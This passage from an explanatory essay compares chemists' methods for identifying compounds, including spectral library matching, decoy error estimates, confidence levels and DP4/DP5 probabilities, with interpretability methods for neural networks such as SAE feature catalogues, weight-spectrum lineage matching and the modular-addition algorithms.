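Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs that other researchers had trained on three layers of Pythia-70M. They checked up to 30 examples from each cluster and counted a feature as a match if, in at least 80% of them, it was unusually active at the final token compared with the surrounding text. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. One feature matched the cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems in 90% of examples and was active in only 0.2% of examples from other clusters.

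Agreement between two instruments is reassuring when at least one is reliable or their errors are unrelated, but neither condition clearly holds here. Nobody has calibrated either method on a model of this kind, and the reliability of SAEs is in dispute. The two models differ in size but learned from the same text, the Pile, so both methods could pick up a regularity in that text that plays no particular role in either model's computation. The test is also easy to pass. With 32,768 features in each of three layers, there are many chances of a match, and a feature that responds to every opening bracket could match the cluster of brackets after function names. The comparison with other clusters would not reveal this, because the researchers chose those clusters at random and few contain opening brackets.

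Gordon and colleagues address the difference in models by noting that their clusters remain coherent in Pythia-70M too. They also caution against overinterpreting the match rate. Several SAE features are usually active on the same token, while their method puts each token in at most one cluster, so even two perfect methods would not match one to one. This is a good reason not to count the unmatched half against the clusters, but it does not make the matched half stronger evidence for them.

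The names of the clusters have a similar weakness. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled each cluster after reading examples from it, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. They also checked 30 random clusters, and in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. So the labels probably summarize the text in the clusters accurately. But a chemist's assignments rest on compounds that other evidence had already identified, and the clusters have no equivalent. Nobody has taken a network with an independently established mechanism for, say, closing quotation marks and recorded its susceptibilities.

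The five induction heads are the closest thing to such a standard in this line of work, and Ji and colleagues have since built another for a related measurement. They first identified a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, using interventions alone. Removing the part of the signal that records which brackets are open reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it near 60%. They then estimated how tightly the data constrain the weights of each of the model's 144 components. The ranking by this estimate agreed fairly well with the ranking by ablation (correlation 0.64). The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, where they had not identified the circuit.

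## Matching an unknown against a reference library

There was no reference library for the susceptibility clusters, whereas chemists have measured the spectra of hundreds of thousands of known compounds. A chemist with an unknown usually searches a library of these spectra for a match before trying the peak-by-peak reasoning used in the ester example. One sample can yield thousands of spectra, too many to interpret by hand.

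Most large-scale searches use tandem mass spectra (MS/MS). The instrument selects ions of a single mass, breaks them up, and records the masses of the fragments. The result is a peak list, which gives the mass and height of each peak.

### Scoring a match

A search program begins with the library entries whose intact ion has nearly the same mass as the unknown's. For each entry it pairs up fragment peaks of nearly equal mass and compares their heights. According to Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants*, the comparison relies mainly on a weighted form of the cosine similarity. The unweighted form is:

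cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the height of peak i in the unknown and bᵢ its height in the library entry, with a zero wherever a peak is missing. The score is 1 if the two spectra have the same peaks in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no peaks. An invented unknown and two invented library entries show how it behaves:

| Fragment mass | Unknown | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|
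| 60 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 85 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 102 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 110 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For entry A, the products of the heights sum to 12,000 (9,000 + 3,000). The square roots are 113.6 for the unknown and 108.6 for the entry, so the score is 12,000 / (113.6 × 108.6), or 0.97. Entry B scores 0.71, although neither spectrum contains the other's second-tallest peak. The tall peak at 60 contributes 10,000 of the 10,600 in entry B's numerator.

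For this reason, programs often require a minimum number of matching peaks as well as a minimum score. GNPS, a large public platform for sharing mass spectra, has used a default minimum score of 0.7 with at least six matching peaks, according to *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching* (Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues, 2017). Both entries in the example would fail, since each shares only two peaks with the unknown. The cosine is one of many possible scores, and *From Spectra to Local Networks* (2025) compares 20 of them.

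### Estimating how many matches are wrong

The chance that a match with a cosine of 0.8 is right depends on the sample, the library and how many peaks the spectra have, so it need not be 80%. Chemists can estimate the error rate with decoys, which are artificial spectra that look realistic but belong to no real compound. Every match to a decoy is wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates roughly how many matches to the real library are wrong. If 1,000 spectra have a match above the threshold in the real library and 10 have one in a decoy library of the same size, the false-discovery rate is about 10/1,000, or 1%.

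Decoys only work if they are as easy to confuse with a real spectrum as a wrong library entry would be. Protein researchers can make good decoys by reversing the order of a protein's building blocks, but most small molecules have no such order. Scheubert and colleagues tried three other methods. The simplest draws peaks at random from the whole library. Another chooses peaks that tend to occur together in real spectra. The most elaborate uses a fragmentation tree, a diagram with the intact ion at its root and a branch for each loss, such as a molecule of water. They make a different fragment the root, keep the same losses, and recalculate all the masses. If a loss would now remove more atoms than a fragment has, they move that branch elsewhere in the tree.

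The researchers then tested the estimates on spectra of known compounds. The random decoys were too easy to reject, and they gave an estimated error rate close to zero when about 15% of the matches were wrong. The other two kinds did much better once the researchers had removed noise from the library. But all the methods were too optimistic because of isomers, and their estimates were again close to zero when the true error rate was below 5%. If the unknown is not in the library but an isomer with a similar spectrum is, the isomer gets a high score, and no decoy resembles the unknown that closely. Decoys estimate the rate of chance matches fairly well, but they underestimate how often similar compounds are confused.

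Scheubert and colleagues also applied the fragmentation-tree decoys to 70 public data sets, setting the threshold for each to give an estimated error rate of 1%. This changed the number of matches by between −92% and +5,705% compared with the default settings. When they required eight matching peaks, a cosine score between 0.50 and 0.60 was most often enough, but when they required only two, it usually had to be between 0.85 and 0.95. A fixed threshold therefore gives different error rates in different projects. For NMR spectra, decoys had received little attention by 2022, according to *Problems, principles and progress in computational annotation of NMR metabolomics data*.

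### What the libraries hold

The largest libraries now cover hundreds of thousands of compounds. The figures below for mass spectra come from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, from GNPS2's *Spectral Libraries*, and from Neumann (2025) for METLIN. The NMR figures come from nmrshiftdb2, an open database of organic compounds, and from Database Commons for NP-MRD, a natural products database.

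| Library | Method | Compounds | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, electron ionization | Mass spectrometry | 382,180 | 431,277 |
| NIST, tandem | Mass spectrometry | 68,635 | 3.2 million |
| GNPS | Mass spectrometry | not given | 2.9 million |
| METLIN | Mass spectrometry | over 931,000 | not given |
| nmrshiftdb2 | NMR | 271,817 | 70,030 measured, 396,583 calculated |
| NP-MRD | NMR | 281,859 | 5.5 million, most of them predicted |

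Most of the spectra in the NMR totals are calculated from known structures, so the totals overstate how many have been measured. Usable measurements are scarce for metabolites, the small molecules of living things. *CASMDB*, a 2026 database that gathers proton NMR data from public sources, covers 1,932 metabolites, while the Human Metabolome Database lists more than 240,000.

Most spectra from untargeted studies, in which researchers record whatever a sample contains, have no match in a reference library. Deleray, Charron-Lamoureux and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules*, report that of more than 1.7 billion public MS/MS spectra, 142,538,419 (8.1%) had a match in the GNPS library.

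The share of molecules that are unknown may not be 92%, because one molecule can produce dozens of different ions, and in extreme cases more than a hundred (El Abiead, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025, *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome*). Some molecules pick up a sodium atom, for example, and others break apart before the instrument is supposed to break them. Many spectra are also too weak to match, or mix fragments from several compounds.

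Researchers disagree about how much of the unmatched data comes from unintended breakage. A study of about 931,000 known molecules attributed around 70% of the ions to it, and concluded that many supposed unknowns are probably pieces of familiar compounds. El Abiead and colleagues object that breakage depends heavily on the experiment. They searched three data sets for the well-known fragments of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and saw them clearly in only one.

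Chemists can reduce the gap by making more reference samples. Deleray and colleagues synthesised hundreds of compounds from one poorly covered family and built a library of 436 of them. They then searched the public repositories again and found that 161,626 spectra already stored there matched 334 of the compounds.

### Why a match alone stops at Level 2

Deleray and colleagues call a match a structural hypothesis. To make clear how well supported such a hypothesis is, many chemists use a scale that Emma Schymanski and colleagues proposed in 2014:

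| Level | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A reference standard agrees with the unknown under the same conditions |
| 2 | Probable structure | A library spectrum (2a) or other diagnostic evidence (2b) points to exactly one structure |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | One or more structures fit, but the evidence does not single one out |
| 4 | Molecular formula | The mass data allow only one formula |
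| 5 | Exact mass | The chemist knows only the mass of a signal of interest |

A library match can reach Level 2 at best. The entry usually comes from another laboratory, often from a different instrument, and it records only how the molecule breaks up. With a reference standard measured on the same equipment, the chemist can also compare retention times, which are how long each compound takes to pass through a column that separates the mixture. This can reveal a mistake that the spectrum doesn't show, because two isomers may break into the same fragments but leave the column minutes apart. A library match can also be wrong because the unknown is an isomer that nobody has entered in the library.

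Even Level 2 requires more than the best score. Boatman, Chappel and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Guidance for Communicating PFAS Identification Confidence with Ion Mobility Spectrometry*, give an example with an instrument that measures the size of ions as they drift through a gas. An unknown measures 200.1 square ångströms, and the library has two isomers that fit in every other respect, at 200.0 and 199.7. The instrument has a resolving power of 50, and separating the isomers would take more than 660, so Boatman and colleagues would report both at Level 3 rather than choose the closer match.

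Some published studies don't follow these rules. Boatman and colleagues examined 38 studies from 2023 that searched for PFAS, the long-lived industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals". Twelve gave no confidence levels. Some of the others assigned Level 2b to a structure but also mentioned possible isomers, which should have put it at Level 3.

Experts also disagree about what a sample contains. Houriet, Manwill and colleagues (2025), in *Multilaboratory Untargeted Mass Spectrometry Metabolomics Collaboration to Identify Bottlenecks*, sent data from an extract of the plant ashwagandha to ten experienced teams. Eight of them chose to analyse the same data set. The organisers combined and checked their answers to compile a list of 142 probable compounds. Each team had reported only 24% to 57% of these. Teams often mistakenly counted several ions of one compound as separate compounds.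 The organisers confirmed 13 of the 142 with standards.

In routine work, the standards a chemist has available limit what they can confirm. Ferri, Caprari and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Aware Molecular Networking for Interpretation of Untargeted LC–HRMS Data*, analysed blood and urine from a driver suspected of taking drugs. An initial test had pointed only to cocaine, but library searches also found a sedative and a cough suppressant. The team had standards for four substances, including cocaine and the sedative. They placed some breakdown products at Level 3 because they could not tell where on the molecule the body had added an oxygen.

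### Matching one language model to another

Identifying a language model is a similar problem. Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of language models, and many are modified versions of a much smaller number of base models. A developer may have fine-tuned a base model (trained it further on new data), removed some of its weights, or merged it with another. People who care about licences or safety want to know which base model a given model came from.

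*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library search that uses only a model's weights. The weights are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it more in some directions than in others. The squares of the stretching factors are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and their distribution is the matrix's weight spectrum. This is a spectrum in the mathematical sense, computed from the weights without running or probing the model.

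In a trained network, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, which gives the distribution a long tail. Zhang and colleagues treat the tail as a power law, in which eigenvalues of size λ occur in proportion to λ^(−α). The smaller the tail index α, the longer the tail. They estimate it with a formula known as the Hill estimator:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ_(n−i+1) / λ_(n−k))

The n eigenvalues are in ascending order, i runs from 1 to k, and k is n/2, so the formula compares each eigenvalue in the upper half with the largest one in the lower half. If a matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the upper two are 4 and 8 and the comparison value is 2. The sum ln(8/2) + ln(4/2) is 2.08, so the tail index is 1 + 2/2.08, or 1.96. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a shorter tail, the index is 2.82.

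Multiplying all the weights in a matrix by the same number leaves α unchanged, because only ratios matter. Renumbering the neurons, which doesn't change what a network computes, also leaves α unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues renumbered the neurons of a model, a direct comparison of the old and new weights gave a similarity of zero, while their own measure stayed at 1.

A layer of a standard transformer has seven of these matrices. A model's signature is the table of tail indices for each matrix type in each layer. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues take one matrix type at a time, rank each model's layers by α, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The similarity score is the average correlation over the seven types. It serves the same purpose as the cosine for mass spectra, and it equals 1 if the layers come in the same order for every type. In one training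 run the researchers followed, the pattern settled after about 16,000 steps. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb the pattern.

The reference library held eight base models, and the test set was 128 models whose documentation named one of the eight as their origin. The method assigns each model to the most similar base model, a rule called nearest-neighbour matching. It was right for 126 of the 128 (98.44%). Accuracy varied mainly for closely related families, such as two versions of Mistral-7B.

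This result is impressive, but the test left out the situation that causes the most trouble in chemistry, an unknown with no entry in the library. Each of the 128 models descended from one of the eight, but the rule would pick one of the eight even for a model that descended from none of them. The researchers would need a threshold to reject such a model, and some of their other comparisons show how hard it would be to set one. The last column in the table gives the result of a method by Yang and Wu (2024) that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. It identifies models by how similarly they respond to the same prompts.

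| Compared with Llama-2-7b | Relation | Similarity of signatures | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.5 | Fine-tuned from it | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7b | Fine-tuned from it | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Version with 30% of weights removed | Derived from it | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Version with 70% of weights removed | Derived from it | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| llama-7b | Trained separately | 0.92 | 0.99 |
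| open-llama-7b | Trained separately | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained separately | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The unrelated llama-7b, an earlier model from the same company, scores 0.92. This is higher than the scores for the version of Llama-2-7b with 30% of its weights removed and for pairs of models related by merging, which score from 0.80 to 0.87. A threshold of 0.95 would keep all the fine-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested and reject all six separately trained ones, but it would also reject the merged models and those with weights removed.

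Comparing outputs works even when a model's weights are secret, but it did worse here. It rated two separately trained models as nearly identical to Llama-2-7b and almost entirely missed the Chinese version. Models with no common ancestor can respond alike, and fine-tuning can make a model respond quite differently from its parent.

We can't estimate an error rate from these scores because Zhang and colleagues did not use decoys. A good decoy would be a separately trained network of the same design, but six of these are too few for an estimate, and training more would take far more computation than generating artificial spectra. Networks with random weights would be quick to make, but they would probably be as easy to reject as the decoys that Scheubert and colleagues made from random peaks.

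### What a match brings with it

Even with a larger library and better error estimates, researchers would learn less from matching a model than chemists learn from matching a spectrum. When a chemist matches a spectrum to the library entry for ethyl acetate, they learn the compound's structure, because the entry was made from a sample of ethyl acetate and chemists had established its structure long before. When Zhang and colleagues match a model to Llama-2-7b, they learn the model's lineage. They do not learn its mechanisms, because the entry for Llama-2-7b contains only a name, a history and a complete set of weights, and researchers have not worked out that model's mechanisms either.

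Identifying a model's lineage may be most like recognising which plant an extract came from. When the ashwagandha teams proposed a compound that chemists had reported only from very different organisms, Houriet and colleagues used the plant's identity to look for a more plausible one. Lineage can help in the same way. Researchers who find a circuit in a base model know to look for it in the models derived from that one, though fine-tuning may have altered it. But Houriet and colleagues could not have worked out the structure of any compound in the extract from the species name.

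The signature changes little under fine-tuning, which makes it good for tracing lineage but a poor guide to mechanism. Fine-tuning changed the outputs of Chinese-Llama-2-7b so much that their similarity to the original model's fell to 0.03, but the similarity between the two models' signatures was still 0.97. The computation must have changed for the outputs to differ, yet the signature hardly reflects that change. Spectra are useful to chemists partly because they change when a compound reacts.

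The signature carries information about ability as well as ancestry. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict how well 499 models do on standard tests, much as chemists can guess a compound's boiling point from those of its relatives. For each model, they averaged the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures, giving closer ones more weight. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71, the predictions were off by 1.95 points on average. The predictions also tracked differences within the same family in most cases. But many different mechanisms could produce the same test score, so predicting the score doesn't identify the mechanism.

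To get a mechanism from a match, researchers would need a library whose entries include mechanisms. Small models built with known internal computations could supply some entries, though it is unclear how much a large language model would resemble them.

### Feature catalogues as a possible library

Public catalogues of sparse-autoencoder features come closer to this, because each entry can have a description as well as a measurement. The website Neuronpedia has a catalogue of 131,072 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google. One language model labelled feature 98758 "references to nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and related spectroscopy data", and another labelled it "NMR spectra and data".

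The rest of the entry fits these labels. The feature is active on 0.029% of tokens, or roughly 900 of the 3.1 million in the text sample. The output tokens it promotes most are two forms of "NMR", with scores of 2.38 and 2.28, followed by "MRI" at 0.91. Further down are "CDCl", the beginning of the formula of a common NMR solvent, at 0.73, and "spectroscopy" at 0.67. But "MemoryWarning" and "Chess" have similar scores, at 0.75 and 0.65, so the lower part of the list is weak evidence.

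The label is probably a good description of this feature, but the catalogue is still not a reference library. Like the names of the susceptibility clusters, its labels were written by language models from the feature's own behaviour, with no independent identification. A chemist would be doing the same thing by recording an unknown's spectrum, writing down what it looked like, and filing the result as a reference. The agreement between the two labels adds little, since both labellers worked from the same feature's behaviour.

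Chemists also keep some computer-generated annotations. GNPS2 lists a separate type of library for those extended from reference spectra to other spectra. Keeping them separate makes sense because they are less reliable than measurements of known samples. But each still derives from a reference spectrum of a named compound, whereas the labels in a feature catalogue rest only on a language model's interpretation of examples.

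On a scale like Schymanski's, the NMR label would probably belong at Level 3, because the evidence equally fits a feature for NMR as a subject, for the abbreviation "NMR", or for the part of a chemistry paper that lists measurements. Researchers could try texts that describe the technique without naming it, and could strengthen or suppress the feature and watch what the model writes. These tests could rule out some of the alternatives, but there is still no counterpart of a reference standard to confirm the one that remains.

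Even a label that everyone accepted would describe only one part of the model, just as the ethyl group was only one part of the ester. We would still not know which earlier components activate the feature or how it affects later ones.

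## Choosing among candidates when no library entry exists

Chemists regularly make compounds that nobody has made before, so no library can hold their spectra. To determine the structure of such a compound, they list the structures it could have, predict a spectrum for each, and compare the predictions with the measurement, much as in the choice between the two esters using Shoolery's rule. This requires a complete list of candidates and a forward model, a calculation that predicts the measurement from a proposed structure.

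### Listing every isomer

The rules of valence fix how many bonds each kind of atom normally forms, so a chemist can list every structure that fits a given formula. The formula C3H8O has eight hydrogens, the most that three carbons and one oxygen can hold, so the molecule has no ring or double bond. The only three possible structures have the oxygen on an end carbon (1-propanol), on the middle carbon (2-propanol), or between two carbons (ethyl methyl ether).

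Larger formulas have far more isomers. C10H22 has 75 and C20H42 has 366,319, so chemists use computers to list them. The first program to do this was DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965 by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. The chemist Carl Djerassi joined them later. DENDRAL used the mass spectrum to work out which groups of atoms had to be present or absent. It then generated every structure that met those constraints, without repeats, predicted a rough mass spectrum for each, and ranked the structures by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one.

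Its modern successors generate all the structures consistent with the data and rank them by probability, as Burns, Mazzola and Reynolds (2019) describe in *The role of computer-assisted structure elucidation (CASE) programs in the structure elucidation*. The programs' main input is two-dimensional NMR, in which each peak links two atoms that are close together along the bonds. The programs first assume that these atoms are at most three bonds apart. Occasionally a peak comes from a more distant pair, so even in chemistry a wrong assumption can exclude the true structure from the list of candidates.

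Most of these programs show which atoms are bonded but not how they are arranged in space. A carbon with four different groups attached can usually have either of two arrangements, so a molecule with seven such carbons has up to 2⁷ = 128 forms, or 64 if we count each pair of mirror images as one because their spectra are identical. Chemists call the remaining forms diastereomers, and much of the work on calculated spectra is about telling them apart.

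### Calculating a spectrum nobody has measured

NMR suits this approach better than mass spectrometry does. Das and Merz (2025) explain in *Exploring the Frontiers of Computational NMR* that chemical shifts follow directly from a molecule's electronic structure, so chemists can calculate them from quantum mechanics. How a molecule breaks up in a mass spectrometer depends on which of many competing reactions happen fastest, and chemists still predict the breakup largely from past data.

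A flexible molecule keeps changing shape, so the calculation begins with a search for its low-energy shapes, or conformers. For each conformer, the program calculates how strongly the electrons shield every nucleus, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation for the behaviour of electrons. It then averages the shielding over the conformers, giving more weight to those with lower energy. The chemical shift is the shielding in the reference compound minus the shielding in the molecule.

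Ermanis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Doubling the Power of DP4 for Computational Structure Elucidation*, tried twelve versions of this calculation on 42 natural products and drugs. The average error ranged from 1.57 to 2.49 ppm for carbon and from 0.13 to 0.18 ppm for hydrogen. The CH2 signals of the two esters are 1.82 ppm apart, at least ten times the hydrogen error, so any of the twelve versions should tell them apart easily.

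Diastereomers are much harder to tell apart. Their carbon spectra typically differ by an average of 1 to 2 ppm, which is about the size of the error in the predicted shifts. Ermanis and colleagues also found that the version with the most accurate shifts was not always the best at choosing the right diastereomer. They suggest that the choice depends on getting the differences between candidates right, and that an error affecting all candidates equally does no harm.

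### Turning errors into probabilities

When several candidates fit fairly well, chemists want to know how much better the best one is. The usual tool is DP4, which Steven Smith and Jonathan Goodman of Cambridge published in 2010. It starts by correcting the calculated shifts for systematic error, by fitting a straight line to a plot of calculated against measured shifts. It then asks how often errors as large as the remaining ones occur in molecules of known structure. For candidate i,

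P(i) = Π_k [1 − T(|e_ki| / σ)] / Σ_j Π_k [1 − T(|e_kj| / σ)]

Here e_ki is the error at nucleus k for candidate i, and σ is the typical size of an error. T is a cumulative probability distribution, so 1 − T is the chance of an error at least that large in the same direction. The products run over all nuclei and the sum over all candidates. Krivdin (2021), in *Computational NMR of Carbohydrates*, gives the equation for a later version, DP4+, which multiplies each of these factors by a similar one for the uncorrected shifts.

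Suppose there are three candidates, each with three carbon atoms, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a σ of 2 ppm. An error of 1 ppm, half of σ, has a tail probability of 0.3085, and an error of 2 ppm has one of 0.1587. Candidate A has errors of 1, 2 and 1 ppm, so its product is 0.3085 × 0.1587 × 0.3085, or 0.0151.

| Candidate | Errors (ppm) | Product | Probability with A, B and C listed | Probability with only B and C listed |
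|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 1 | 0.0151 | 98.4% | – |
| B | 2, 4, 3 | 0.000241 | 1.6% | 99.7% |
| C | 4, 6, 4 | 0.0000007 | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The probabilities depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, so using that distribution makes the method overconfident. The Goodman Group (2010) therefore recommends the t-distribution, which has thicker tails.

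DP4 also treats all candidates as equally likely before the measurement, which Bayes' theorem does not require. *A Bayesian approach to NMR crystal structure determination* (2019) applies the same kind of reasoning to crystals and gives each candidate a prior probability that can reflect its stability. A chemist who dismisses the ring peroxide in the ester example as unlikely is informally using a prior of this kind.

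### When the right structure is not on the list

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of DP4. Suppose A is the true structure but the chemist did not think of it. B's errors are unchanged, but its probability rises from 1.6% to 99.7%, which is higher than A's was. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the method always favours something, even when every candidate fits badly.

*A Strategy for the Best Candidate Selection from an Ensemble*, a poster by Waked, Argyropoulos and colleagues from a company that sells structure-elucidation software, reports a test on the malaria drug artemisinin. The test started with a wrong structure and a handful of its isomers, and DP4 assigned the wrong structure a probability of 99.97%. When the software generated a fuller list that included the right structure, DP4 assigned that one 99.83%, so a chemist could not have told from the two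 percentages which result to trust.

The chemists who isolated littordial F, a compound from the leaves of a guava relative, published the wrong structure. They had settled on a skeleton of four fused rings and used DP4+ to choose between two arrangements at one carbon. Another group later showed that one of the rings was the wrong size, so both candidates were wrong. Marcarino, Cicetti and colleagues use this case in *A critical review on the use of DP4+ in the structural elucidation* to warn that a DP4+ result can be no more reliable than the list of candidates. They also found that about 70% of published DP4+ calculations compared only two candidates.

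Adding structures to the list also increases the chance that a wrong one will fit by luck. Marcarino and colleagues recommend using other evidence to shorten the list before the calculation. Even when the list includes the right structure, the calculation can rank a wrong one higher. For another natural product, cryptoconcatone H, DP4+ gave the correct structure a probability of 0.1% and gave 99.9% to a candidate with nearly the same shifts.

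Howarth and Goodman (2022), in *The DP5 probability, quantification and visualisation of structural uncertainty in single molecules*, describe a method that does not assume the correct structure is among the candidates. DP5 uses a carbon spectrum to estimate the probability that a single proposed structure is correct, without comparing it to any rival. To do this, the program estimates the distribution of calculation errors to expect at each carbon in the structure. It draws on the known errors for 63,542 carbon atoms in 5,140 molecules from a public database, giving more weight to atoms in similar surroundings.

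The program then combines the results for all the atoms into one score, using a geometric mean so that one atom with a poor result does not determine the score. To convert the score into a probability, Howarth and Goodman compared the scores of correct pairs of structure and spectrum with those of mismatched pairs from the same database. The probability never exceeds about 72%, because the calculated shifts are off by 1.57 ppm on average, and with errors that large a wrong structure sometimes fits as well as the right one.

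In a test on 13 structures that chemists had published and later corrected, DP5 gave 12 of the original, wrong structures a probability at or near zero. It preferred the wrong structure for the other compound, whose correct structure contains many bromine atoms, which make the calculation less accurate. In three other cases, DP5 also gave the corrected structure a low probability. In one of these, a peak had been missed. DP4 had given the wrong structure 100%, but once the peak was included, DP5 gave the right structure 21.6% and the wrong one 0%.

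DP5 gives up information by dropping DP4's assumption that the correct structure is among the candidates. In 42 problems where the candidates did include the right diastereomer, DP4 identified it 19 times and DP5 16 times. Howarth and Goodman recommend using both, with DP5 as a check on whether any candidate is plausible.

### Machine learning on both sides of the problem

Machine learning can now replace the slow quantum calculation, reducing a check that used to take months of processor time to seconds. Kotlyarov, Howarth and Goodman (2026), in *DP5 without DFT*, trained a neural network on 22,349 records of molecules with measured carbon spectra. For each carbon atom, the network predicts 99 percentiles of the likely shift, so its output includes the uncertainty as well as the value.

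One test of the new score used 24 published structures that chemists had later corrected, including the earlier 13. With a quick search for conformers, the correct structure scored higher than the original in all 24. Choosing the structure with the smaller average error was right in 23, so these cases do little to show the value of the new score. A larger test provides better evidence. It used 5,000 correct pairs of structure and spectrum and 5,614 wrong pairs in which the formula still matched. The average errors of the two groups overlapped a great deal, while the new score separated them much more clearly.

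This system checks a structure that someone has proposed, but other systems propose structures themselves. Alberts, Zipoli and Laino (2025), in *Setting New Benchmarks in AI-driven Infrared Structure Elucidation*, trained a transformer to propose structures from an infrared spectrum and the molecular formula. On measured spectra of small molecules, its first suggestion was right 63.79% of the time, and one of its first ten was right 83.95% of the time. This is remarkable because chemists mostly treat the lower half of an infrared spectrum as a fingerprint. But ten suggestions are not a complete list of isomers, and in about one case in six the right structure was not among them. A chemist can catch many of these failures by calculating an NMR spectrum for each suggestion and comparing it with the measured one, because the forward model does not depend on where a candidate came from.

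### What supplies the candidates for a network

The valence rules cover almost every stable organic compound, including those no chemist has thought of, but no similar rule limits what a neural network can compute. A researcher could list the subsets of a network's components, but each subset would show only where a mechanism might run, not what it computes. There are also too many subsets to check. Pythia-1B, as Ji and colleagues divided it, has 144 components, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A researcher could instead list all the short programs in some programming language, but the network's mechanism may not be short in that language.

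Researchers therefore draw their candidates from mathematics they already know. One of the clearest examples comes from spectroscopy. To measure distances in a protein, chemists can attach two magnetic tags and record a signal that oscillates faster the closer the tags are. Recovering the distances from the noisy signal is difficult because very different sets of distances can produce nearly the same signal. A small neural network called DEERNet does this well, and *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2021) investigates how.

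The simplest version has two layers of weights. The input is ordered by time and the output by distance, but training leaves the signals between the layers in no particular order, so the weights look like noise. Amey and colleagues looked for a rotation of these intermediate signals that makes them as smooth as possible across the training set. The rotation loses no information because it is exactly reversible. When they applied it to the first layer, they saw a regular wave pattern.

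People who knew signal processing could recognise the layer's function from a Fourier transform of that pattern. The layer removes high-frequency noise and the part of the signal that does not oscillate, and it appears to rescale the frequencies by taking a cube root. The rescaling makes physical sense because the signal's frequency depends on the inverse cube of the distance. The second layer turns fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances. It responds to slightly distorted sine waves and produces patterns that resemble Chebyshev polynomials, which mathematicians use to approximate functions.

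Amey and colleagues checked this interpretation by building a replacement for the network from standard filters and a matrix that converts time to distance. It performed about as well as the network, though some inputs required adjustments to the filters. The replacement's success shows that these operations are enough for the task. It is weaker evidence that the network performs them in the same way, and it does not test the Chebyshev polynomials, because the replacement's matrix comes from a different calculation. The interpretation was the same, apart from minor details, in all 100 networks trained from different random starts.

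They call the amount of specialist knowledge this required "discomfiting". Someone who didn't know what a notch filter was would have seen only a striped picture. They also remark that so far their networks have learned only mathematics that people already know, and that unknown mathematics might turn up one day. The first half of this remark is hard to interpret, because familiar operations may be common in small networks trained on physical signals, but they are also the only ones a researcher can recognise. Even the choice to look for smooth signals came from an expectation about the answer.

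### Modular addition and its second algorithm

With modular addition, the missing candidate did turn up. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the network mentioned earlier that adds by a Fourier method. It is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, but its method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, by its cosine and sine. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network multiplies these values in the combinations that give the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, such as

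cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The sum is 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. Keeping only the corresponding frequencies left its performance intact, and removing them ruined it.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some similar networks use a different algorithm, although a reader of the earlier work could reasonably have concluded that transformers add on a circle by adding angles. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead. For 9 and 5, which add up to 2 on a clock face, the midpoint lies in the direction of seven o'clock, halfway out from the centre. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies at one o'clock. One and seven are opposite each other, so both midpoints are on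 the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices, so the paper calls this algorithm the "Pizza" and the older one the "Clock".

The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. On a single circle, with θ as the angle of one step, the score for a possible answer c is proportional to

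Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. These are the scores for the right answer to three sums on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ten and four are opposite on the clock, so their midpoint is its centre, which carries no information about the sum. A Pizza network can still get such sums right by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. Its scores still depend on the difference between the two numbers, and Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the algorithms apart.

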